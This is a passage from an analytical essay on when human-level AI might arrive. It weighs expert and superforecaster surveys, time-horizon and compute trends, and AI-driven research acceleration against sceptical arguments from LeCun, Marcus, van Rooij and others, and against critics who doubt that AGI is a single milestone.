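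### What an 80 per cent chance means

In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median estimate of 80 per cent for the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this does happen before 2100, their median estimate for the year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

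Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI is a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also can't cost more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median of 2050 is a conditional forecast, like Vera's in the earlier example, so the unconditional median would be later. An expert who held exactly the panel's figures would multiply the conditional chance for each date by 0.8 to get her overall chance.

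| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

She therefore puts the chance of AGI by 2050 below 50 per cent. Her overall chance reaches 50 per cent when her conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 divided by 0.8). If her chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, this happens halfway through, in 2057 or 2058.

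Strictly speaking, nobody can do this calculation for the panel, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. For example, three panellists might put the chance of AGI arriving before 2100 at 60, 80 and 95 per cent. They might put the chance that it comes by 2050, if it does arrive before 2100, at 20, 50 and 90 per cent, not necessarily in the same order. Multiplying the medians, 80 and 50 per cent, gives 40 per cent, but the panel's median chance of AGI by 2050 depends on who gave which answers.

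| Chance before 2100 | By 2050 if it arrives (first pairing) | Overall by 2050 | By 2050 if it arrives (second pairing) | Overall by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 90% | 54% |
| 80% | 90% | 72% | 20% | 16% |
| 95% | 20% | 19% | 50% | 47.5% |
| **Median: 80%** | **50%** | **30%** | **50%** | **47.5%** |

So the same set of answers could give a median chance of 30 per cent or 47.5 per cent by 2050, depending on which panellist gave which. To find the actual median, the institute would have to multiply each panellist's two answers, then take the median of the results. As a rough guide, 40 per cent by 2050 is still reasonable, and better than assuming an even chance by the headline year.

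### Trends that point to early dates

People who expect human-level AI within ten years mostly get there by extending trends. The best-known trend is the growth in models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to models. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and later updates show the horizon for a 50 per cent success rate rising from a few minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026.

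The horizon is much shorter if the model has to be reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute gives Mythos Preview a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate. METR published this figure in May, while LEAP's experts were still answering their survey. Their median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the horizon doubles every four to four and a half months. At four months per doubling, the 80 per cent horizon would need a little over nine doublings to grow from three hours to a working year of 2,000 hours, which would take about three years, until the spring of 2029.

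Kokotajlo thought a model would need a time horizon of one working year before it could take over coding completely. He had previously said three years, but lowered the figure because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The new figure may well be right, but the change shows how much the forecast date depends on a guess about the horizon required. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding. People also disagree about whether to expect the doublings in time horizon to get faster, which can change the forecast a lot. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the trend has become hard to check.

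By August the three preferred to estimate what they call coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1.5 means that engineers work one and a half times as fast as they would without AI. The three find how quickly the part above 1 doubles, then extend the trend until uplift reaches the level they would expect from a machine that can replace the engineers. If uplift starts at 1.5, these doublings take it to 2, then 3, then 5. Uplift is closer to what they want to know than success on test tasks, although someone still has to estimate how fast the engineers would have worked without AI.

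The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, not just coding ones, into one score for each model. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began rising much faster in 2024, and it has since risen by roughly 15 points a year. The index is good evidence that progress hasn't stalled, but it can't give an arrival date because there is no agreed score at which a model becomes human-level.

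Much of this progress depends on computing power, and companies are buying more of it every year. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77 per cent more than in 2025. If their spending grew at that rate for five more years, it would pass $12 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world economy's current annual output. Spending growth will therefore probably slow in the 2030s, unless AI has made the world much richer by then. This is a reason to put a good deal of probability on human-level AI arriving in the next few years, and a lower probability on each year after that if it hasn't.

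### AI doing AI research

The forecasts with the earliest arrival dates rely on a feedback loop. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. If they become good enough to do most AI research, each model could help build a better one sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

In the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) by moving their forecasts sharply earlier. They now all think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably exist sometime in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could not have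 both.

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research takes off in 2027. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, partly because the group expected less help from AI before that point. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and by November he and his colleagues had returned to 2027.

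They deserve credit for publishing and explaining these changes. But dates that can move by years within months are fragile, and METR's estimate is itself uncertain, since METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a bit under 50 per cent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He points out that small differences in how quickly an exponential trend accelerates can lead to very different forecast dates.

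Researchers disagree about whether the loop will be explosive. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They agreed that recursive improvement was possible, but those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. People at the companies see unreleased models and know how much of the work those models do, but they also work among colleagues who believe in the project, so it's hard to say which group is better placed to judge. The idea is no longer fringe. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its co-authors, along with people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

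The proof of the Riemann hypothesis strengthened the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about advanced AI for decades, thinks the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him and notes that a week earlier forecasters still expected the proof in 2035. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks the proof shows that AI has passed the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field, and that something other than a lack of raw intelligence held the models back elsewhere.

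Yudkowsky's version is the more careful one because it depends on testing. A computer can check a proof in Lean line by line. It can also check whether a new training method gives a better benchmark score, but the experiment may need thousands of chips for weeks, and the benchmark may not measure what the researchers care about. Wang's version assumes that what people find hardest is also hardest for machines. That is hard to believe when machines can prove theorems but miss the faults in their own research papers.

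Even a Superhuman AI Researcher would not necessarily be AGI as LEAP defines it, since it might excel at AI research and still be a poor lawyer or teacher. People who expect the loop to work would say that such a machine could quickly fix its own weaknesses. That seems plausible for skills it can practise on a computer, but it is less clear for skills that depend on slow feedback from the world, such as running a company for several years.

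### Shane Legg's forecast

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, is unusual in giving both a probability and a definition. In an earlier podcast interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Patel asked him how to measure progress towards AGI. Legg said that by AGI he meant a machine that can do the kinds of mental work most people can do, and perhaps other kinds too. Since nobody could ever list everything people can do, he proposed testing a machine on a wide range of tasks, then looking for new ones on which it does worse than people. If people try and still can't find any, he would consider the machine an AGI for practical purposes.

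In December 2025 Legg split AGI into two stages, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers everything human minds have done, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. He also made the search for failures stricter by proposing that teams of people spend months looking for weak points, with full access to every detail of the system.

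In mid-September 2026, Legg was still comfortable with his estimate of a 50 per cent chance by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He also thought it premature for executives at Nvidia and OpenAI to declare that AGI had arrived. By the end of November he had raised his estimate to 65 per cent, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The magazine omits the word "minimal" but describes the change as a rise from the earlier 50 per cent, so both figures probably refer to minimal AGI.

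Inc. Russia connects the change to November's scientific results but does not give Legg's own reasons. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems, and the Riemann proof followed six weeks later. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, can think of nothing remotely comparable in the history of mathematics. VentureBeat reports that a sixteen-year-old student had also been solving conjectures in combinatorics with an AI system on her laptop.

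However, these results aren't very directly relevant to minimal AGI, because most people don't prove famous theorems. They are more relevant to Legg's second stage, full AGI. A machine could do some of the things he reserves for full AGI and still fail his test for minimal AGI, because it would fail if it couldn't do even one ordinary task that most people can.

According to Tom's Guide, Legg's colleague Demis Hassabis said in April 2026 that models still fall short of human-level intelligence because they don't keep learning from experience, lose track of information in long tasks, and make basic errors of logic. The proof is some evidence against the last claim but not much against the first. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to get governments and the public to take the subject seriously. His dates may still be sincere, but this is a reason to give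 them less weight than a probability he would have to defend.

### Why a distant deadline helps

Human-level AI can be likely to arrive by 2100 even if all of these early dates are wrong. Someone might expect slow progress, with only a 1 per cent chance in any given year that it will arrive if it hasn't already. On that estimate, the chance that it won't arrive in any of the seventy-four years from 2027 to 2100 is 0.99 to the power of 74, or about 48 per cent, so arrival by 2100 is slightly more likely than not.

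| Chance in each year | Chance by the end of 2030 | Chance by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 31% |
| 1% | 4% | 52% |
| 2% | 8% | 78% |
| 3% | 11% | 90% |

An 80 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2100 requires only about a 2.2 per cent chance each year. People who disagree sharply about whether it will arrive by 2030 can therefore still largely agree that it will arrive by 2100. Someone who thinks language models are a dead end, and that a replacement will take thirty years to invent and another twenty to perfect, would still expect human-level AI in 2076.

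The calculation wrongly treats all doubt as doubt about timing, when some doubts don't shrink with time. If Searle is right about what programs can do, a machine running one still won't understand anything in 2100, so it won't satisfy someone who requires understanding. A person who gives Searle a 30 per cent chance of being right, and otherwise expects a 2 per cent chance of success each year, should multiply 78 per cent by 0.7, which gives about 55 per cent. To get well below even odds for 2100, a sceptic needs a reason to think either that human-level AI can't be built or that people will stop trying to build it.

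### What could still prevent it

Governments or companies could decide to stop AI development, though the AI Futures forecasts for 2027 explicitly assume that they won't. Hindustan Times reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry-wide cap on AI development. Zvi writes that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

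Support among researchers for slowing AI development may be growing. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 34 per cent of researchers preferred slower global progress over the next five years, and the same share preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The surveys used different samples and questions, so some of the change may not be real.

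A slowdown could easily delay human-level AI by years, but delaying it past 2100 would be much harder. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction, describes decisive action by the American and Chinese governments that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That would be a huge political achievement by present standards, but superintelligence would still arrive sixty years before 2100.

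People could refrain from building human-level AI for a long time, but this would probably be harder than refraining from cloning humans. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being in the thirty years since scientists cloned a sheep, but a cloned human would bring its makers little money and no military advantage. Human-level AI might bring a great deal of both. Chips will probably also get cheaper, so a ban would have to cover more and more people who could afford to break it.

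A catastrophe could halt AI development even if a treaty could not. A major war might destroy the few factories that make the most advanced chips, and a long depression could end spending on data centres. The AI Impacts survey forecasts assume no such disruptions, so an overall estimate for 2100 should be somewhat lower. Even so, most disasters would delay the work by years or decades, and it would remain unfinished in 2100 only if people became unable or unwilling to resume it.

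## The view that it will not arrive by 2100, or not by present methods

People who doubt that human-level AI is coming may doubt only that language models will lead to it, or they may doubt that any machine can reach it. The first group can still expect human-level AI by 2100, built by other methods. The two doubts need different evidence, though people often call both scepticism about AI.

### Learning from the physical world

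Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks, which include language models. He has long said that machines will one day outdo people in every field, but he doesn't think they will do it by predicting text. He thinks an intelligent being needs a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets it predict what an action will do before trying it. Babies build one by watching and handling things, but language models have to build theirs mostly from text, and people seldom write down what everybody already knows.

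LeCun supports this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At two megabytes a second, the eyes have sent the brain about 10^14 bytes in that time, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. A person would need well over 100,000 years to read that text. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because much visual data is repetitive and children born blind can grow up just as intelligent. LeCun could answer that blind children still touch things and move around.

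In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) restates the argument as a claim about learning. A large enough neural network could hold a world model, so the question is whether it can learn one from text alone, which can be tested at least in part. On a podcast in 2022, LeCun gave the example of an object on a table, which moves with the table when you push it. He believed that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Language models now answer such questions easily, so text evidently contains more information about how objects move than he thought.

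But describing a table is easier than clearing one. LeCun's reply to Musk about self-driving cars is the same argument in its current form.

He has also argued that long answers are bound to go wrong. If each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* words stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. At one error per thousand words, an answer of 1,000 words has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and one of 10,000 words has almost no chance. The argument would hold if models couldn't recover from mistakes, but they now check their work and go back to correct it.

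METR's figures for Claude Mythos Preview give a rough test of LeCun's formula. The model succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. If errors built up at a constant rate, as the formula assumes, it should succeed about 32 per cent of the time on sixteen-hour tasks, but METR estimated at least 50 per cent. METR's measurements are uncertain at that length, so this is only weak evidence against the formula.

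### Reliability and unfamiliar cases

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks handle cases like their training examples well and unfamiliar cases badly. In the 1990s he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even numbers, which end in 0. A person who had seen those examples would copy an odd number correctly. The network didn't, because it had never had to produce a 1 in the last place.

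Marcus believes that language models have the same weakness on a far larger scale, which would explain why they can answer one question brilliantly and the next foolishly. He wants to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. Guerzhoy classifies Marcus's argument partly as a claim that language models cannot represent what human-level language requires. This claim is stronger than LeCun's because, if it is true, no amount of extra training would help.

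Astra's scores on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 weaken the strong version of this view. The complaint about reliability is better supported, because Mythos Preview's time horizon is much shorter when it has to succeed reliably, and the model Mollick tried missed faults in a research paper it had written.

In 2022 Marcus offered Musk a bet that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029, and named five things he thought AI still wouldn't be able to do:

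- follow a film and explain its characters' motives
- do the same for a novel
- cook competently in any kitchen
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- turn any published mathematical proof into a form that software can check

The other side would win the bet if AI succeeded at three of the five tasks. The mathematical task looks closest, given the Lean proofs of November 2026, although "any published proof" is a demanding standard. Models can discuss films and novels well, but whether they do so reliably enough is debatable. AI is still far from doing the kitchen task.

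Marcus could also claim some credit for the Riemann proof, because Lean is the kind of rule-following program he wants neural networks to work with. If such combinations reach human level, people will disagree about whether language models succeeded or were not enough on their own.

### What researchers expect of scaling

Many researchers share some of these doubts. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey. Of the 475 respondents, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

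This figure doesn't measure when researchers expect AGI, though people often quote it as evidence that AGI is far away. The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. The two surveys had different respondents, so their results can't be combined exactly, but together they suggest that many researchers expect a new approach to be invented fairly soon. The word "current" is also ambiguous. Companies keep adding to their models, for example by training them on problems with checkable answers or giving them other programs to use, and respondents in 2025 may have differed on whether the result counted as a current approach.

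*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the disagreement persists even when everyone uses the same definition. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average expert on the panel saw a 28 per cent chance that AI in 2030 would be little better than it was at the time of the survey, and a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. Given how much models have improved since then, 28 per cent now looks too high.

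The panel was also asked whether, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The median expert gave this a 60 per cent chance, and a quarter of the experts put it below 30 per cent. About a year after the forecasts came out, Alpöge announced his proof, with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. This early success is consistent with a 60 per cent forecast but counts against the forecasts below 30 per cent. It also suggests that experts who expect slow progress can be badly wrong about what is difficult for machines.

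### A proof that learning is too hard

A sceptic who expects no human-level AI by 2100 needs an argument that covers methods nobody has invented yet. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue mathematically that nobody could find the right program for human-level AI by learning from data in any realistic amount of time. They accept that the mind is a kind of computation, so they don't rely on Searle's claim that behaviour isn't intelligence.

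They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has everything real engineers lack. She can draw as many samples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones from the future. She has to find a program, no longer than her computer's memory allows, that behaves at least slightly like a human. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B_s* is the set of human-like ones in situation *s*, her program *A* must satisfy

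Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B_s*] ≥ |*B_s*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction is the success rate of guessing. If ten of a thousand possible behaviours are human-like, guessing works 1 per cent of the time and Ingenia has to do a little better. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as the length *n* of the situation's description grows, but no faster than the inverse of a fixed power of *n*. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time she tries.

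Van Rooij and her colleagues then use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies pairs, each consisting of a string of bits and one further bit. It also guarantees that either some short, fast program predicts the further bit perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which is true. This is hard because data from a simple hidden rule can look completely random to anyone who doesn't know the rule, and good encryption relies on this.

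1. If Ingenia had a practical learning method, it would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Run it on the samples, then test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beats chance, a perfect program exists, and if it doesn't, none does.
2. No practical method solves Perfect-vs-Chance. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved this in 2022, given assumptions that most of his colleagues accept but nobody has proved.
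3. Therefore Ingenia has no practical learning method.

"Practical" here means that the time required grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Without such a method, the time can grow much faster. If each extra character in the description of a situation doubled it, 300 more characters would multiply it by more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that a human-like machine "within the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely. If they are right, faster computers would hardly improve the odds of human-level AI by 2100.

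Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the step from Ingenia's problem to Perfect-vs-Chance. Ingenia needs a method that learns from human behaviour, whereas Perfect-vs-Chance needs one that learns from any data a computer can generate efficiently, including deliberately scrambled data. The proof therefore shows only that no practical method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It is a bit like arguing that a school can't work out its timetable because timetabling in general is computationally hard.

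Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people who play chess make legal moves, and people who write English mostly follow its grammar. Guerzhoy shows why this structure matters by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The same steps then lead to the conclusion that no computer can feasibly learn to sort those photographs, though neural networks have done so since 2012.

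One possible defence of the proof is that people can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, so some human behaviour must be as hard to learn as scrambled data. Guerzhoy replies that learning becomes easier if the data include the written steps, and that if the data leave them out, the task may be impossible but also uninteresting. For example, neither a machine nor another person could learn to predict messages that somebody encrypts with a secret random key, and nobody would consider the person less intelligent for failing.

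The theorem is also supposed to rule out doing even slightly better than chance, which existing models already seem to do. Almost any random string of letters would be a bizarre reply to a typed question, while language models usually give a reply that a person might have given. GPT-4.5 did this well enough to pass the Turing test. Van Rooij and colleagues say that this likeness disappears under rigorous testing, and they are right that models often go wrong in ways people don't. But a model with many strange failures can still do better than chance. Strictly speaking, the theorem is about what happens as situations get longer without limit, so no test can refute it, but it also has little bearing on situations of the length people actually face.

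Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has shown that learning human behaviour is infeasible. In his 2026 paper, he adds that physical processes on Earth have already produced human minds. If producing them is intractable, then either most computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard, or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Van Rooij could answer that evolution's task was easier than Ingenia's because it didn't involve matching anyone's recorded behaviour. That seems right, but engineers who only want a machine that can do the same work don't have to match it either.

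### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith go further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They claim that engineers can never build a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow, and they compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They are optimistic, however, about narrower uses of AI.

1. An AGI needs intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
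2. The only way to engineer that is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean a system like the weather. It draws in energy, so it never settles into a fixed state, and its parts and their functions change over time. Small differences at the start can also lead to large ones later, so nobody can say for certain whether it will rain a week from Saturday. In 2025 they published a second edition with the same core argument.

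Premise 4 is a stronger claim than it first appears. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that known kinds of mathematical model fail, not that all possible kinds do. He also notes that a textbook they rely on rejects the idea that complex systems are incomprehensible.

Even if premise 4 is true, premise 2 is probably false. Suppose nobody can ever model one person's brain well enough to predict what she will say. That would count against mind uploading, but it wouldn't stop somebody from building a machine that speaks as sensibly as she does. Simon (2023), in a review of the book, draws a comparison with hurricanes. Forecasters may be unable to predict exactly where a particular hurricane will come ashore, but they can build a model that behaves as hurricanes generally do. To build an AGI, engineers need to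 match the human mind's level of intelligence, not its complexity. Rapaport similarly distinguishes between producing the same results as a brain and producing them in the same way.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that computers can beat people at Go, but only because Go has fixed rules, while ordinary life is itself a complex system that no program can predict. Simon responds that people deal with hurricanes largely by using imperfect computer forecasts. If imperfect models are good enough for coping with the world, a machine can cope with them too. If they aren't, people can't cope either, and a machine could fail in the same way and still be human-level. Rapaport argues similarly that self-driving cars would not need a mathematical guarantee of safety to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

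Simon accepts that it is worth investigating whether human intelligence depends on the brain being such a messy, changing system. But he doubts that this would rule out intelligent machines, because computers can run complex systems too. For example, a neural network's internal settings change constantly during training, and small differences can lead them to develop differently. Nobody designs the finished network from a mathematical model of what it will do.

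The book's claims about conversation are the easiest to test. Rapaport quotes Landgrebe and Smith as saying that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and one of their chapters argues that conversation machines are "doomed to fail". They could fairly say that five or even fifteen minutes of small talk is not mastery, but models have come much further than their argument would lead anyone to expect. The book's case may well hold up against copying brains, but not against matching what people can do.

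### If people stop

Human-level AI could be possible and still not exist in 2100 because people had stopped working on it. A war or an economic collapse could prevent it only by happening first, which limits how much such disasters can lower the odds. A model of this could combine a 2.2 per cent yearly chance of human-level AI arriving while research continues with a separate yearly chance of a disaster that ends AI research for the rest of the century.

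| Yearly chance of a permanent stop | Chance of such a disaster by 2100 | Chance that human-level AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 81% |
| 0.2% | 14% | 76% |
| 1% | 52% | 63% |
| 2% | 78% | 50% |

Disasters alone bring the forecast down to even odds only if permanent ones are about as likely each year as human-level AI itself.

The timing of a ban wouldn't be random, because governments are most likely to agree on one when human-level AI looks close and frightens them. A ban could therefore stop development just before it succeeds, but it would still have to last until 2100.

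Funding could also run out if investors lose interest. Landgrebe and Smith describe two earlier slumps in AI, after the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, and thought a third was starting in the autumn of 2021, about a year before ChatGPT was released. The earlier slumps delayed the field but did not end it, and a slump that lasted until 2100 would be much longer than either.

Electricity is a more definite limit. The median expert in the survey by Murphy and colleagues expected AI to use 7 per cent of American electricity by 2030, about seven times its share in 2025. If its share kept growing at that rate, AI would need all the country's electricity by about 2037. The growth has to slow down, and the same experts expected only 12 per cent by 2040. Expensive power could therefore delay human-level AI for a long time if the only way to reach it is to build ever larger data centres. But the human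 brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence doesn't inherently need much power. An energy shortage would delay human-level AI until 2100 only if the shortage lasted and researchers also failed for seventy years to find a more efficient method.

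## The view that there is no single invention to wait for

Some critics deny that human-level AI is a definite thing that could arrive, so they reject the assumption behind both the forecast that it will arrive in 2042 and the forecast that it never will. They think asking when AI will be invented is like asking when transport was invented. Boats, railways and aeroplanes were developed at different times, so transport as a whole has no date of invention.

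The critics have three independent reasons. Emily Bender thinks "artificial intelligence" is a label for unrelated technologies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no level of ability will bring a sudden change in the world. Yann LeCun thinks the word "general" makes no sense, because human intelligence isn't general either.

### A label for unrelated technologies

Bender (2026), a linguist, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the field's name has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The name comes from a proposal by John McCarthy and three colleagues, who wanted money for a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. They hoped to work on programming languages, artificial neurons, the difficulty of computations and several other problems. According to Bender, they needed a name that would cover all of these and appeal to a funder, and they also wanted to distance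 themselves from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field.

Today people apply the term "artificial intelligence" to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, transcribe speech, match photographs of faces and write text. Bender says that engineers built each of these systems for its own purpose. She thinks that grouping them suggests a single technology that does all of these things, which would have to learn very flexibly. During the "AI winters", when funders lost patience with the field, researchers kept working on many of the same practical problems but often stopped calling the work AI.

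She declines to define the term. Anyone who defines it by comparison with people has to decide whether a machine must do something that only people could do before, or everything people can do. A mechanical calculator would have passed the first test, and nobody has a complete list of the abilities that the second would require.

The history is mostly right, but it proves less than Bender wants. Artzi (2025) describes looking for something nefarious in the origin of the name and finding only ordinary academic marketing, in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*. A name chosen for marketing can still refer to something, as "Greenland" does, even though Erik the Red is supposed to have picked it to attract settlers.

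Bender's claim that the systems are separate also fits language models badly, since one model can translate, write code and work on proofs. Bender would say that such a model only manipulates the forms of words, and that readers imagine a mind behind them because that is how people make sense of any text. Even if she is right, one program is still doing several jobs. Her argument is a good objection to the question "Will AI be invented?", but it doesn't apply to the narrower question of whether one machine will do nearly all the mental work people do. Similarly, "medicine" is a loose label, but people can still sensibly ask when a particular disease will be cured.

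### Why nothing sudden might happen

Narayanan and Kapoor expect machines to keep getting more capable. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay for their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone who watched the first bomb explode could tell that it worked, and the weapon helped to end a war within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AGI will not be so easy to recognize or have such an immediate effect.

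The main reason for this view is that a technology changes the economy only as people adopt it. Companies have to turn a model into useful products, train their staff and reorganise the work, and governments have to settle the rules. This took decades with electricity and computing. Even during the Industrial Revolution, which was remarkable for how long its growth lasted, annual growth averaged less than 3 per cent, so the economy took more than twenty-three years to double.

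Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that every kind of definition fails. OpenAI's Charter, for example, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They reply that this describes the state of the world, not the machine. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, which a laboratory test of the AI couldn't determine. Other definitions require humanlike inner workings, which are very hard to observe. Benchmarks are easier to use, but developers can improve a model's score without making the model more useful. They conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, from what it went on to do.

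This is persuasive about the economy, but it concerns adoption more than invention. Historians can date the first public power stations to the early 1880s, even though they can't name the year in which electricity transformed the world. Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI systems. In *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum finds it hard to see how such systems would not be AGI or close to it. Someone could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about adoption and still give human-level AI an 80 per cent chance by 2100.

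Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement. If AI made AI research enormously faster, some of AI's effects might come suddenly. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic makes that possibility harder to dismiss than it was in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the important threshold would then be automated AI research, which might come long before or long after AGI. That seems right, and is a good reason to forecast the two separately.

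### Whether people are general

On a podcast in December 2025, LeCun said "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks people are specialists who feel general because they can't imagine the problems they would be hopeless at.

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out the argument in full in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history, isn't good at chess compared with computers. It is no longer difficult to write a program that beats him, and he seems good only because other people are worse. LeCun's explanation for why people play badly is that human brains don't have enough memory to search through all the possible moves.

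Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. No finite brain can be the best at everything, but Hassabis thinks a human brain could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He also finds it amazing that creatures who evolved to hunt and gather invented chess. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

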